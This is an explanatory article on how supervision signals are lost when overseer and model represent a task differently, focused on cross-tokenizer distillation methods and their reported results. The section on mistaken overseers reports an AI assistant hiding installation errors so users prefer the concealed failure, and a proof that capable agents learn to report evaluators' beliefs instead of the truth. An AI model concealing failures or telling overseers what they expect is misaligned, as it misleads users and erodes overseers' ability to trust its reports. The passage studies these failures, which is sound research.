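# What supervision loses when overseer and model represent the task differently

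## Supervision signals and how they can fail to carry over

Developers shape AI systems partly through feedback, a signal from outside the model that marks some outputs as better than others. The source of that signal, the overseer, may be a person who compares two answers, a large language model that grades a smaller one, or a researcher who builds a detector for some concept inside the model. Each overseer gives feedback in its own units. A person judges answers as "polite" or "correct", while a language model assigns numbers to pieces of text from a fixed list. The model being trained also has its own units, which may not match the overseer's. This mismatch is called a representation gap, and it may cause some of the feedback to be changed or lost. Researchers can measure the loss quite closely between two language models, because they can read both models' probabilities, but measuring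 it is much harder when a person supervises a model whose concepts the person lacks.

### Tokens, distributions and divergence

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, define a tokenizer as a vocabulary, the set of all possible tokens, together with a function that turns any text into a sequence of them. Most new models have their own tokenizer, so two models often split the same text in different places. For example, one may split "happy" into "hap" and "py", and another into "ha", "pp" and "y". *SimCT* (2026) gives this example and proposes a way to train one model on another's feedback when their vocabularies differ.

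At every step the model outputs a next-token distribution, which is a probability for each token in its vocabulary. After "The sky is" it might give "blue" 0.7 and "clear" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. With the first tokenizer above, the probability of "happy" is the probability of "hap" times the probability of "py" given "hap".

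To train one model on another's probabilities, developers need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(u) · log( p(u) / q(u) )

The sum runs over all units u. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It also depends on the order of the distributions. If a teacher gives two options 0.5 and 0.5 and a student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(student‖teacher) is about 0.37 nats and KL(teacher‖student) about 0.51. Forward KL, with the teacher first, grows very large when the student puts almost no probability on something that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, with the student first, mainly penalises probability that the student puts where the teacher puts little.

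### Where feedback comes from

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. An ordinary training label gives one correct token, whereas the teacher's distribution also ranks the alternatives, so it carries more information per position. In offline distillation, the student learns from a fixed collection of texts, often written by the teacher. When the student later has to continue from its own mistakes, it encounters contexts that the collection never covered. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a classical bound for this effect. Under a bounded-cost assumption, a small imitation error ε on the states the expert visits can grow, in the worst case, to a total cost of order εT² over T steps.

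On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Offline distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose board positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning on final results is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. In one of the post's examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens where the reasoning began to go wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

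On-policy distillation has spread because it takes little compute. In Qwen team figures cited by Thinking Machines, it brought a small model to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that use the method. It also describes the form that needs the least compute, in which the teacher scores only the token the student chose. The score is the teacher's log probability for that token minus the student's. A negative score lowers the token's probability but doesn't indicate which token would be better.

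Reward models carry human preferences into training. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a model that gives each response a single score. In the common design that *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes, a language model reads the prompt and response, and a final layer converts its internal state at the last token into the score. Developers usually fit the model with the Bradley–Terry formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the probability that people prefer response A to response B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 imply that people pick A about 73% of the time, as do scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and a reward model as a proxy rather than "an absolute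 measurement device".

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand French and a thousand English sentences, fit a linear classifier to tell them apart, and then use it to detect French in other text. Because the researcher picks the concept and labels the examples, a probe can only be trained to detect distinctions the researcher thought to draw.

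An ontology is the set of objects, features and relations in which a person or a model describes the world. Lang and Forré (2025) define this mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. A person has a finite set of features. The ontology assigns every possible course of events a strength for each feature, and the person gives each feature a weight for how much they like it. The value of a course of events is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. For example, a code reviewer might give weight 3 to whether a program runs and weight 1 to whether it is readable. A program that runs (strength 1) and is half readable (strength 0.5) is then worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5.

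### The supervision interface

Before feedback can train a model, someone has to decide what to compare with what. Song and Zheng write that teacher and student probabilities "must refer to comparable events". If both models share a tokenizer, the events are the tokens, so there is little to decide. Otherwise, someone has to construct a common set of units, called the supervision interface.

*SimCT* formalises this for language models. Call the common set U. After the text h that the student has written so far, a map Πₜ takes the teacher's predictions to a distribution qₜ over U, and a second map Πₛ takes the student's predictions to a distribution qₛ over the same U. Training then reduces a divergence D between the two:

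loss(h) = D( qₛ(· | h), qₜ(· | h) )

Ordinary on-policy distillation is the special case in which U is the shared vocabulary and both maps leave the probabilities unchanged. When the tokenizers differ, the simplest U contains only the tokens found in both vocabularies. A richer U also includes short strings that both models can produce, each with its own tokens. For example, it could include "Happy" even if the two models split the word into pieces with none in common. The maps then need more than one next-token distribution from each model, because the probability of a string depends on the conditional probabilities of its tokens.

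The same scheme describes other kinds of overseer more loosely. When a person compares two answers, the common units are "A is better" and "B is better", and anything else the person noticed can affect the training signal only through that choice. For a probe, the units are its builder's labels. Neither overseer has a full distribution to compare with the model's, so the mathematics applies less well than the idea does. But the choice of U still determines which disagreements can produce a training signal.

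### What merging units removes

A coarser U has practical attractions, since it contains fewer units and coarse units are easier to match. The cost is exact for one kind of merging. Suppose a designer groups the units of U and adds up the probabilities within each group. *SimCT* proves that the KL divergence between student and teacher can then only fall or stay the same, provided the teacher gives some probability to everything the student does. The proof splits the original divergence into two parts:

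KL over fine units = KL over groups + Σ qₛ(group) · KL within the group

The last term measures the disagreement within each group, weighted by the student's probability for that group. Merging removes only this term.

Take a student and a teacher that continue the sentence "Take these tablets", with three continuations in play.

| Continuation | Student | Teacher | Contribution to KL(student‖teacher) |
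|---|---|---|---|
| "once a day" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 × log 3 ≈ 0.66 |
| "once a week" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 × log ⅓ ≈ −0.22 |
| "with food" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | ≈ 0.44 nats |

If we merge the first two into one unit, "some schedule", the student and teacher both give it 0.8 and both give "with food" 0.2, so the divergence is zero. Within the merged unit, the student splits its probability 0.75 to 0.25 and the teacher 0.25 to 0.75, a divergence of about 0.549 nats. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives the 0.44 that merging removed. Zero is the minimum of the loss, so the gradient is also zero and training on this interface does not change the student. It still recommends the wrong schedule three times as often as the one the teacher prefers. More data of the same kind would not help, because every example would use the same merged unit.

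How much information a merge loses depends on where the student and teacher disagree. Combining "once a week" with "with food" leaves about 0.38 of the 0.44 nats. A merge loses nothing if both models divide probability within the merged group in the same proportions. Coarse feedback is therefore not always poor, and the number of units alone is not enough to judge its quality.

The guarantee covers only the addition of probabilities. It does not cover the many practical schemes that score strings in other ways, including *SimCT*'s own training method, which averages the log-probability over a string's tokens to avoid penalizing strings with many tokens, then rescales the scores to sum to one. Suppose one model produces "happy" as two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another produces it as a single token with probability 0.25. Both models give the word a probability of 0.25, but before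 rescaling, the first model's score is 0.5 and the second's is 0.25 because they split the word differently.

### Four failures

Losing a distinction like this is only one way feedback can go wrong between overseer and model. An editor marking up a manuscript runs into four such failures.

*Discarded signal* is feedback that is dropped because it applies to a unit the recipient doesn't have. For example, an editor comments on page 212, but the author's copy ends at page 200. Similarly, when one language model teaches another using only the tokens in both vocabularies, the teacher's predictions for other tokens go unused. The information still exists, so a better interface may recover it.

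*Misassigned signal* is feedback attached to the wrong counterpart. Suppose an editor writes "cut the second paragraph on page 40", but the author's copy has different page breaks, so the author cuts a good paragraph. The same can happen with tokens. If the teacher's tokenizer splits "Let's" into "Let" and "'s" while the student's keeps it as one token, a method that pairs tokens by their order matches the teacher's score for "'s" to the student's next token. Every score after that is also off by one place. The error is not obvious from the training loss, because the loss can still be computed at every position.

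An *encoding artefact* is feedback that reflects how the overseer encodes the task rather than what it judges good or true. For example, the editor's software is set to American English and underlines every "colour". Minixhofer and colleagues give an example from tokenizers. Suppose a vocabulary contains the token "World". When a model with this vocabulary meets the tokens "Hello" and "Worl", the next letter is almost certainly not "d", because the tokenizer would then have produced "World" instead. The model is therefore right to give "d" a very low probability, even though that probability is absurd for English text. A student that reads single bytes and copies this probability would learn to avoid spelling "World". Greater precision does not necessarily fix this. Song and Zheng report on a method that transfers the teacher's probabilities to the student byte by byte. In one code-writing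 setting, its byte-exact targets for whitespace made the student's indentation collapse unless training left those positions out.

An *unexpressed distinction* is a difference that matters but that the overseer's own representation cannot express. The editor, for example, reads no Russian and so has no view on which of two translations is faithful. Lang and Forré's framework separates the actual strength of a feature from the strength a person believes it to have, and feedback depends only on the believed strength. The code reviewer might have a third feature, "leaks passwords", with a weight of −10, but no way to recognise a leak, so that the believed strength is always zero. A safe program and a leaky one that otherwise look alike would then both score 3.5, although the leaky one is worth −6.5. Nobody can work out the weight on leaks from the scores alone, because weights of −10, 0 and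 +10 all predict the same feedback. A reviewer with no concept of a leak would also produce the same scores. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the set of differences in value that the feedback leaves open even when an analyst knows exactly how the reviewer forms beliefs.

This last failure is the hardest to repair because an unexpressed distinction never enters the signal. In the first three failures, the overseer has made a usable judgement that doesn't carry over properly, so better alignment can in principle fix them. To recover an unexpressed distinction, the overseer needs new concepts or outside help to translate it into terms the overseer already has.

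### Mistaken overseers and overseers who see too little

Feedback is often wrong for reasons unrelated to differences in units. A quiz marker who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark "Canberra" wrong, even though the marker and the contestants share every relevant word. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers training in which the evaluator cannot observe the truth directly and must reward answers according to its own best guess. It proves that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every "robustly capable" agent ends up reporting what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. The proof does not require the evaluator and agent to differ in vocabulary or concepts. Teacher models also make errors that a shared tokenizer would not prevent. Song and Zheng note that in mathematical reasoning, a fixed teacher's continuations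 become less accurate as the student's text grows longer.

Other overseers have the right concepts and sound judgement, but too little evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Two installations fail, one with a visible error and one with the error hidden. If the user takes a clean log to mean a 90% chance of success, the hidden failure has an expected value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the visible failure has 0, so the user prefers the hidden one. Training that treats this preference as a judgement of what actually happened rewards hiding the error. The user knows what a failed installation is, and the full log would have shown that both installations failed.

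*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) measured how much extra evidence can change a judge's scores. The same judge, using the same scale, scored the individual steps of an agent on household tasks, first seeing only the events up to each step, then more and more of what came after. Steps moved an average of 1.95 places in the judge's ranking when it saw each step's immediate result, and 3.30 places when it saw the whole record. In one task, the judge at first gave little credit for opening a microwave. The score rose to 0.66 once the record included heating a mug, and to 0.76 with the complete record.

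Real cases mix these problems. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved a grasp when the hand was merely in front of the ball. The viewers had the concept "grasped", but the video showed too little and led them to a false belief. A mathematician who faces a proof beyond their competence is a more borderline case, because they know what "correct" means and can read every line but cannot tell whether the proof is correct. One way to separate the causes is to give the overseer the full record and correct any false beliefs about it. If the overseer can now tell the good output from the bad one, the problem was missing evidence or a false belief. If the two still look the same, the overseer's representation is the more likely cause, and more evidence of the same kind will not help.

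## Distillation between models with different vocabularies

Suppose a developer wants to distil the model that splits "happy" into "hap" and "py" (the teacher) into the one that splits it into "ha", "pp" and "y" (the student). If the teacher gives "hap" a probability of 0.6 at the start of the word and the student's vocabulary has no such token, nothing in the student's distribution corresponds to that 0.6. The models also predict at different positions. After "ha", the student has to predict its next token, but the teacher makes no prediction there because that point lies inside its "hap". The teacher's only internal boundary falls after the third letter and the student's fall after the second and fourth, so the models share only the boundaries at the start and end of the word. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*,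 call these shared boundaries sync points.

### How far vocabularies overlap

NVIDIA publishes software for this kind of distillation. Its guide, NVIDIA's *Cross-Tokenizer (X-Token) Off-Policy Distillation*, gives the overlap between six tokenizers. Each figure is the number of tokens that two vocabularies have in common, divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary. A selection of pairs shows the range:

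| Pair | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 0.63 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B and Qwen3-8B | 0.51 |
| OLMo2-8B-SuperBPE and gpt-oss-20b | 0.37 |

These counts can overstate the problem, because the tokens models use most tend to be in both vocabularies. *SimCT* measured how much of a teacher's probability falls on shared tokens at 263,817 positions in text that students wrote. The overall average was 95.6%, and the averages for individual pairs ranged from 94.0% when Phi-4-mini taught Gemma-2-2B to 99.3% when Qwen2.5-7B taught Phi-4-mini.

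Even vocabularies that overlap heavily can differ in important tokens. Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 overlap more than any other pair in NVIDIA's table, but Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) found in *X-Token* that none of Llama's 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers has a counterpart in Qwen3's vocabulary. Llama encodes "201" as one token, while Qwen3 splits it into "2", "0" and "1". For a Llama student learning arithmetic from Qwen3, those 1,100 tokens probably matter more than thousands of shared word pieces.

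### Text alone, or shared tokens alone

A developer can avoid the comparison by having the teacher write answers and training the student on them as ordinary text. The student's tokenizer splits the answers, so neither mismatch arises, and the method works even if the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. But this loses both the teacher's ranking of alternatives and the benefits of on-policy training.

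Training on plain text from the teacher can still work well. Wang and colleagues tested it with three teachers and one student, Qwen3.5-2B, which averaged 24.7% on six mathematics and programming benchmarks before training. Text from Qwen3-32B raised the average to 33.8% and text from GLM-Z1-9B raised it to 34.9%, but text from MiniMax-M2.7 raised it only to 26.4%. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, plain text beat all three older methods tested that use the teacher's probabilities. But the plain-text runs lasted three epochs instead of two and used a learning rate twenty times as high.

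The simplest way to use the probabilities is to keep only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Where the token boundaries agree, the developer deletes all other tokens from both distributions, rescales each distribution to sum to one and compares the two as usual. The remaining signal reaches the right token, but the method loses the probabilities of the deleted tokens and all signal from stretches like "happy", where the boundaries disagree.

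*SimCT* calls this baseline SimpleOPD and tested it on three teacher–student pairs, with five training runs for each. Every student first trained on 10,000 of its teacher's answers (a warm start), then went through on-policy distillation. Training on shared tokens alone added only 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points to the students' average scores on four mathematics and programming benchmarks.

The same paper also estimates how much restricting distillation to shared tokens lowers scores by itself. VibeThinker-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B share a tokenizer, so ordinary on-policy distillation works between them, and the student averaged 52.9 with it. The experimenters then treated part of the vocabulary as if the two models did not share it. Distillation on the remaining tokens reached 48.7 with 85% of the vocabulary shared and 46.6 with 55% shared. Removing the first 15% of the vocabulary therefore lowered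 the average by 4.2 points, and removing another 30% lowered it by only 2.1 more.

### Matching by rank

Universal logit distillation (ULD) uses every token's probability but ignores which token it belongs to. It sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the absolute differences between the two sorted lists. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the student gives "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.7. Both lists sort to 0.7 and 0.3, so the loss is zero and the student keeps favouring "no". If the student gave "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the loss would be 0.2, even though it would favour the same answer as the teacher.

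ULD still transfers the shape of the distribution, such as whether the teacher's probability sits on one token or spreads over many. The shape can help if another signal shows which token is right. Minixhofer and colleagues class ULD among the methods that work only alongside a main objective, such as predicting the next token of real text. Sreenivas and colleagues used it this way to train Llama-3.2-1B on a fixed collection of text. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the student averaged 36.8% on five benchmarks, barely above the 36.6% it reached on the same text with no teacher. With Phi-4-mini as the teacher, it averaged 38.3%.

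GOLD, which researchers at Hugging Face introduced in 2025, applies the KL divergence token by token where tokens have an exact counterpart in the other vocabulary, and uses ULD's rank matching for the rest. The loss is a weighted sum of the two parts. Sreenivas and colleagues show that GOLD can do worse than ULD alone.

The trouble comes from the common part of the loss. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The student can therefore raise its probability on common tokens by lowering the logits of all the others. For a student token j outside the common set, with logit z(j), Sreenivas and colleagues derive the gradient

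∂loss/∂z(j) = p(j) · M

where p(j) is the student's probability for the token and M is the teacher's total probability on common tokens. Neither factor can be negative, so this part of the loss can only push the token down. Suppose the student gives "201" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher has 0.95 of its probability on common tokens. The gradient is then 0.38, and training lowers "201" whether or not 201 is the right answer. The ULD part of the loss does not correct this reliably, because it may pair "201" with an unrelated token of similar rank.

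On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the Llama student scored 2.6% after GOLD training with Qwen3-4B, down from 5.7% before training. Training on the same text without a teacher gave 10.3%, so the teacher's feedback made the student worse at arithmetic. ULD alone gave 14.6%. GOLD gave 16.5% with Phi-4-mini, a teacher whose vocabulary contains all 1,100 of Llama's multi-digit numbers. In a shorter experiment, an OLMo-2-1B student learning from Qwen3-4B had the same problem, scoring 4.1% with GOLD and 31.6% with ULD.

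### Comparing strings instead of tokens

Two models that split "happy" differently can each assign a probability to the whole word. Approximate likelihood matching (ALM), the method of Minixhofer and colleagues, runs both tokenizers over a text, finds the chunks that begin and end at shared boundaries, and multiplies each model's token probabilities within each chunk. For example, a teacher that gives "hap" 0.6 and then "py" 0.6 gives "happy" 0.36, while a student that gives its three tokens 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 gives the word 0.18.

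A full comparison would also need the probability of every other chunk that could have appeared, and there are infinitely many. ALM therefore reduces each comparison to two outcomes, this chunk or anything else. In the example, it compares 0.36 and 0.64 for the teacher with 0.18 and 0.82 for the student, a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats. The training signal applies to the right text, and the loss reaches its minimum only when the two models agree. But the teacher supplies only one probability per chunk, so the student cannot learn from this comparison that the teacher favours "glad" over "sad" when it doesn't write "happy". Minixhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is sparse and offer an optional second loss, which trains the student's internal activations to resemble the teacher's at the same points in the text.

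ALM also has to correct for the encoding artefact that makes "d" improbable after "Worl", since two chunks can cover the same letters but carry different information about what comes next. It multiplies each chunk's probability by the probability that the next token begins with a space, a line break or another character that never occurs inside a token. For "Worl", this rules out a following "d" in both models. When the teacher's probability of such a boundary is too low, ALM skips the chunk. Minixhofer and colleagues report that this correction improved performance substantially.

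*SimCT* also works with strings, but it compares many candidates at each position instead of one. Once the student has written a response, the method runs both tokenizers over it and scans their boundaries from left to right, closing a unit each time the boundaries coincide. The word "happy" becomes one unit because any finer division would cut through one of the tokens. The candidates are all the shared tokens plus all the multi-token units found in the response. Both models score every candidate at each position, and the method compares their scores using a reverse KL divergence.

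In 900 responses, *SimCT* found 30,215 of these units, with a median length of four characters. About 29% were words or pieces of words, and most of the rest were operators, punctuation, code and numbers. With the units added, the interface represented an average of 99.5% of the teacher's probability, up from 95.6%. That measure somewhat overstates coverage, because it counts all of the teacher's probability for "hap" once "happy" is in the interface, including the part that would have led to "happen". The units also come from text the student wrote, so the interface can still miss alternatives the student never produced.

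The averaging in *SimCT*'s scores can make equal probabilities look different, and it can also hide real differences. In the example above, the teacher's score for "happy" is 0.6 and the student's is about 0.56, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of two. Averaging still worked better in practice. With Qwen2.5-7B teaching Gemma-2-2B, it gave an average of 32.8, compared with 32.0 for the plain product of probabilities.

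The main experiment compared methods on the three teacher–student pairs. Each figure is the mean of the four benchmarks over five training runs:

| Teacher and student | Warm start | Shared tokens only | ALM | GOLD | SimCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B | 30.9 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Phi-4-mini | 51.3 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| Phi-4-mini to Gemma-2-2B | 31.1 | 31.5 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 32.6 |

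SimCT performed best on every pair and every benchmark, and took only about 6% longer to train than the version that used only shared tokens. Merging its units into coarser ones generally gave smaller gains. In the experiment with an artificially restricted vocabulary, SimCT recovered 82% of the loss when 85% of the vocabulary was shared, and 75% when 55% was shared.

Further tests suggest that the units help because they carry signal missing from the shared tokens. *SimCT* trained students on only half of the units and measured how much of the method's advantage over SimpleOPD remained. Units where shared tokens held little of the teacher's probability preserved 88% of the advantage, compared with 75% for a random half and 56% for units where shared tokens held a lot. Numbers, code and operators also helped more than word pieces and formatting. The teacher's uncertainty at a position made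 almost no difference.

Vocabulary mismatch was not the main obstacle for the Gemma student. SimCT raised its score by less than two points, while its teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 59.3. Even Gemma-2-9B, a teacher that needs no vocabulary correction because it shares the student's tokenizer, brought the score only to 33.8. A student this small, trained this briefly, seems to learn little from any teacher.

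### Moving probability between vocabularies

The remaining methods translate one model's distribution into the other's vocabulary. X-Token does this with a projection matrix, a table of weights with a row for each student token and a column for each teacher token. If a student token has an exact counterpart in the teacher's vocabulary, that counterpart gets all the weight in the row. Otherwise the teacher's tokenizer splits the student token's text into pieces, and each piece gets about a tenth of the weight of the one before it. For "201", the weights are about 0.90 for "2", 0.09 for "0" and 0.01 for "1". Each row keeps at most four entries.

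To translate the student's distribution, X-Token multiplies each token's probability by the weights in its row and adds up the results for each teacher token. A KL divergence then compares the translated distribution with the teacher's. Sreenivas and colleagues call this loss P-KL. It no longer lowers the student's probability on numbers by default, because probability on "201" now counts as probability on "2".

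The translation loses information, however. If the student gives "201" a probability of 0.5 and "204" a probability of 0.3, the result is about 0.72 on "2", 0.07 on "0" and less than 0.01 on "1" and "4" together. Swapping the probabilities of the two numbers would give almost the same result. The projection mainly rewards starting with the right digit, and the student probably has to learn much of the choice between numbers from the ordinary next-token loss that X-Token trains on at the same time.

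That was enough to improve the Llama student's arithmetic. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the student scored 15.5% on GSM8K using P-KL, compared with 2.6% using GOLD. The P-KL score was also higher than the 12.9% the student reached with Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker teacher that shares its tokenizer.

A second version, H-KL, keeps GOLD's split but uses the projection matrix to enlarge the common set. For example, it pairs the student's "Hundreds" with the teacher's "Hund". Which version works better depends on the tokenizers:

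| Teacher of Llama-3.2-1B | GOLD | P-KL | H-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.0 | 38.9 | 35.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 38.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |

These are averages over five benchmarks. With Phi-4-mini the important tokens already match, so an exact comparison is better than a blurred one. Sreenivas and colleagues choose between the versions by checking before training whether the tokens that matter for the task have counterparts. The check is automatic, but someone has to know which tokens matter. That is easy for numbers, but it is less clear which tokens to check when the student is meant to learn law or Korean.

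Exact translation between vocabularies is possible in principle. The probability that the teacher's text continues with "ha" is the total probability of all teacher tokens that begin with "ha", plus the probability of "h" followed by a token that begins with "a". Longer strings can require sums over many more token sequences, which makes the exact answer slow to compute. According to *SimCT*, Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2026) calculate a model's likelihoods under another tokenizer by using the structure of byte-pair encoding, the usual procedure for building a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs. Their methods include exact solutions for special cases, a lossless general procedure, and faster approximations.

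Byte-prefix marginalization (BPM), the method of Wang and colleagues, gets close to an exact translation at low cost. It translates the teacher's distribution into the student's vocabulary by comparing the bytes that tokens stand for. At a sync point, a routing rule sends the probability of each teacher token to the longest student token with which it begins. If no student token fits, the probability goes to a residual category. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher that gives probability to "then" and "they", which the student's vocabulary lacks:

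| Teacher's next token | Teacher's probability | Target from shared tokens only | Target from BPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| "then" | 0.22 | dropped | included in "the" |
| "they" | 0.12 | dropped | included in "the" |
| "a" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| "an" | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| No matching student token | 0.10 | dropped | 0.10 in the residual |

Mapping "then" to "the" makes sense because a student without the token "then" would write the word as "the" followed by "n". Comparing only shared tokens drops 44% of the teacher's probability, and rescaling the rest inflates "a" and "an". In BPM, the residual prevents this inflation. The student's probability on all tokens outside the target goes into a residual of its own, so the loss can teach the student to reserve 0.10 for other tokens without specifying which ones.

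BPM needs an extra step when a student token begins inside a teacher token. It keeps only the teacher tokens that match what the student has written since the last teacher boundary, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and assigns those probabilities to student tokens according to the letters that remain. In "happy", the student's final "y" begins inside the teacher's "py", after the "p". If the teacher gives "py" a probability of 0.6, "pen" 0.2, and nothing to any other token that begins with "p", then "y" gets 0.75 and the other 0.25 goes to the continuation that makes "happen".

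The opposite problem arises when one student token covers several teacher tokens. Reasoning models write a marker when they finish reasoning and begin their answer. The student, Qwen3.5-2B, treats the marker as one token, but the teacher, GLM-Z1-9B, splits it into three. No single GLM token begins with the whole marker, so the routing rule would give the student's marker token a target near zero and train the student never to stop reasoning.

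BPM corrects this by multiplying the teacher's probabilities for the tokens it would use to write the marker. In Wang and colleagues' example, these are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, so the product is about 0.60. BPM adds this product to the marker's target and subtracts it from wherever the routing rule had sent the first token's probability, so the total does not change. The product is a lower bound on the teacher's probability of writing the marker, since the teacher could also produce the same text with other tokens.

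BPM leaves a token out of the loss if it touches no sync point, as with the student's "pp", which begins inside "hap" and ends inside "py". These tokens and the spanning tokens make up less than 1% of positions. At the rest, the target is exact if the student's tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits. Real tokenizers occasionally take a shorter one, but Wang and colleagues found no detectable difference when they checked individual positions. They also don't use the target for tokens that contain only spaces or tabs, because the exact target had done harm there.

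### Results that disagree

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B with each method on 20,000 mathematics and programming problems. The student's average over the six benchmarks started at 24.7:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Teacher's text only | ULD | GOLD | SimCT | BPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 35.3 | 39.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 41.5 |
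| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 38.7 |

BPM closed 33.5%, 43.9% and 34.4% of the gap between the student and each of the three teachers. The best of the other methods closed between 19.9% and 26.6%. BPM's lead comes partly from tuning, because its figures use the best of three divergences, while the other on-policy methods kept their published settings. With its default divergence, BPM scored 35.8, 38.6 and 33.8, only 0.5 points ahead of the best alternative for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 ahead for MiniMax-M2.7. Each method was trained only once per teacher, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs.

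SimCT's results are the most puzzling, because it won every comparison in its own paper but here left the student within two points of its starting score with two of the three teachers. One likely reason is the length of the responses. *SimCT* capped them at 4,096 tokens. Wang and colleagues ran their student in a mode that reasons at length before answering, with a limit of 27,648 tokens, which gives errors much more room to build up. In runs of about 156 steps, the student trained with SimCT fell into endless repetition by step 24 with MiniMax-M2.7 and after step 74 with GLM-Z1-9B. The table reports the best checkpoint of each run, so the 25.0 for MiniMax-M2.7 comes from a student that had barely trained.

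*SimCT* also started with students already trained on 10,000 of their teacher's answers, whereas Wang and colleagues started from the released model. This earlier training may have kept the students in contexts where the teacher's feedback was useful. That explanation would fit the result with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, where SimCT stayed stable and was the strongest of the older methods. Qwen3-32B belongs to the student's model family and splits text most like the student does.

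The choice of divergence probably matters too. SimCT uses reverse KL, and BPM collapsed with MiniMax-M2.7 when Wang and colleagues used a softened reverse KL with it. Its best score in that run was 28.5, compared with 38.7 under forward KL. But reverse KL alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between SimCT and BPM, because with GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, BPM reached 36.8 under the softened reverse KL, more than ten points above SimCT.

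It is also unclear whether the two papers tested the same method. In the "then" and "they" example, Wang and colleagues show SimCT keeping only shared tokens and dropping the other 44% of the probability, which is what SimpleOPD does. SimCT would also include "then" as a unit if the student had written it somewhere in the response. If Wang and colleagues implemented SimCT as they illustrated it, the low scores are better evidence about shared tokens than about SimCT's units.

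SimCT, X-Token and BPM each came first in their own developers' tests, which used different students, benchmarks and training schedules. There is stronger evidence for repairing the interface than for any one repair, because SimpleOPD came last among the distillation methods on all three of *SimCT*'s pairs and the restricted-vocabulary experiment measured the loss directly. Ranking the repairs would require training the same student with SimCT's units and with BPM's targets, using the same divergence and warm start, over several runs, and neither paper does this.

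## Training collapses caused by a few mismatched tokens

Most mismatched tokens do the student little harm, but in two experiments from 2026, errors at a small share of positions ruined a whole training run. Benchmark averages don't show this unevenness. The student stopped finishing its answers in the first experiment and lost the ability to write working programs in the second. The two models in the first experiment had the same vocabulary, so a developer would have seen no need for any of the repairs described above.

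### The student that forgot how to stop

A language model ends a response by producing a stop token, which tells the software to end the text there. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 200 steps on mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The student is a base model, which has mostly learned to continue documents, and it ends a response with an end-of-text token. The teacher is a chat model and uses an end-of-turn token. Both tokens exist in both vocabularies. But when the student ends an answer with its usual token, the teacher gives that token almost no probability, even if it would also have stopped there. The low score is an encoding artefact, because it reflects which token the teacher uses to stop and not whether the answer should end.

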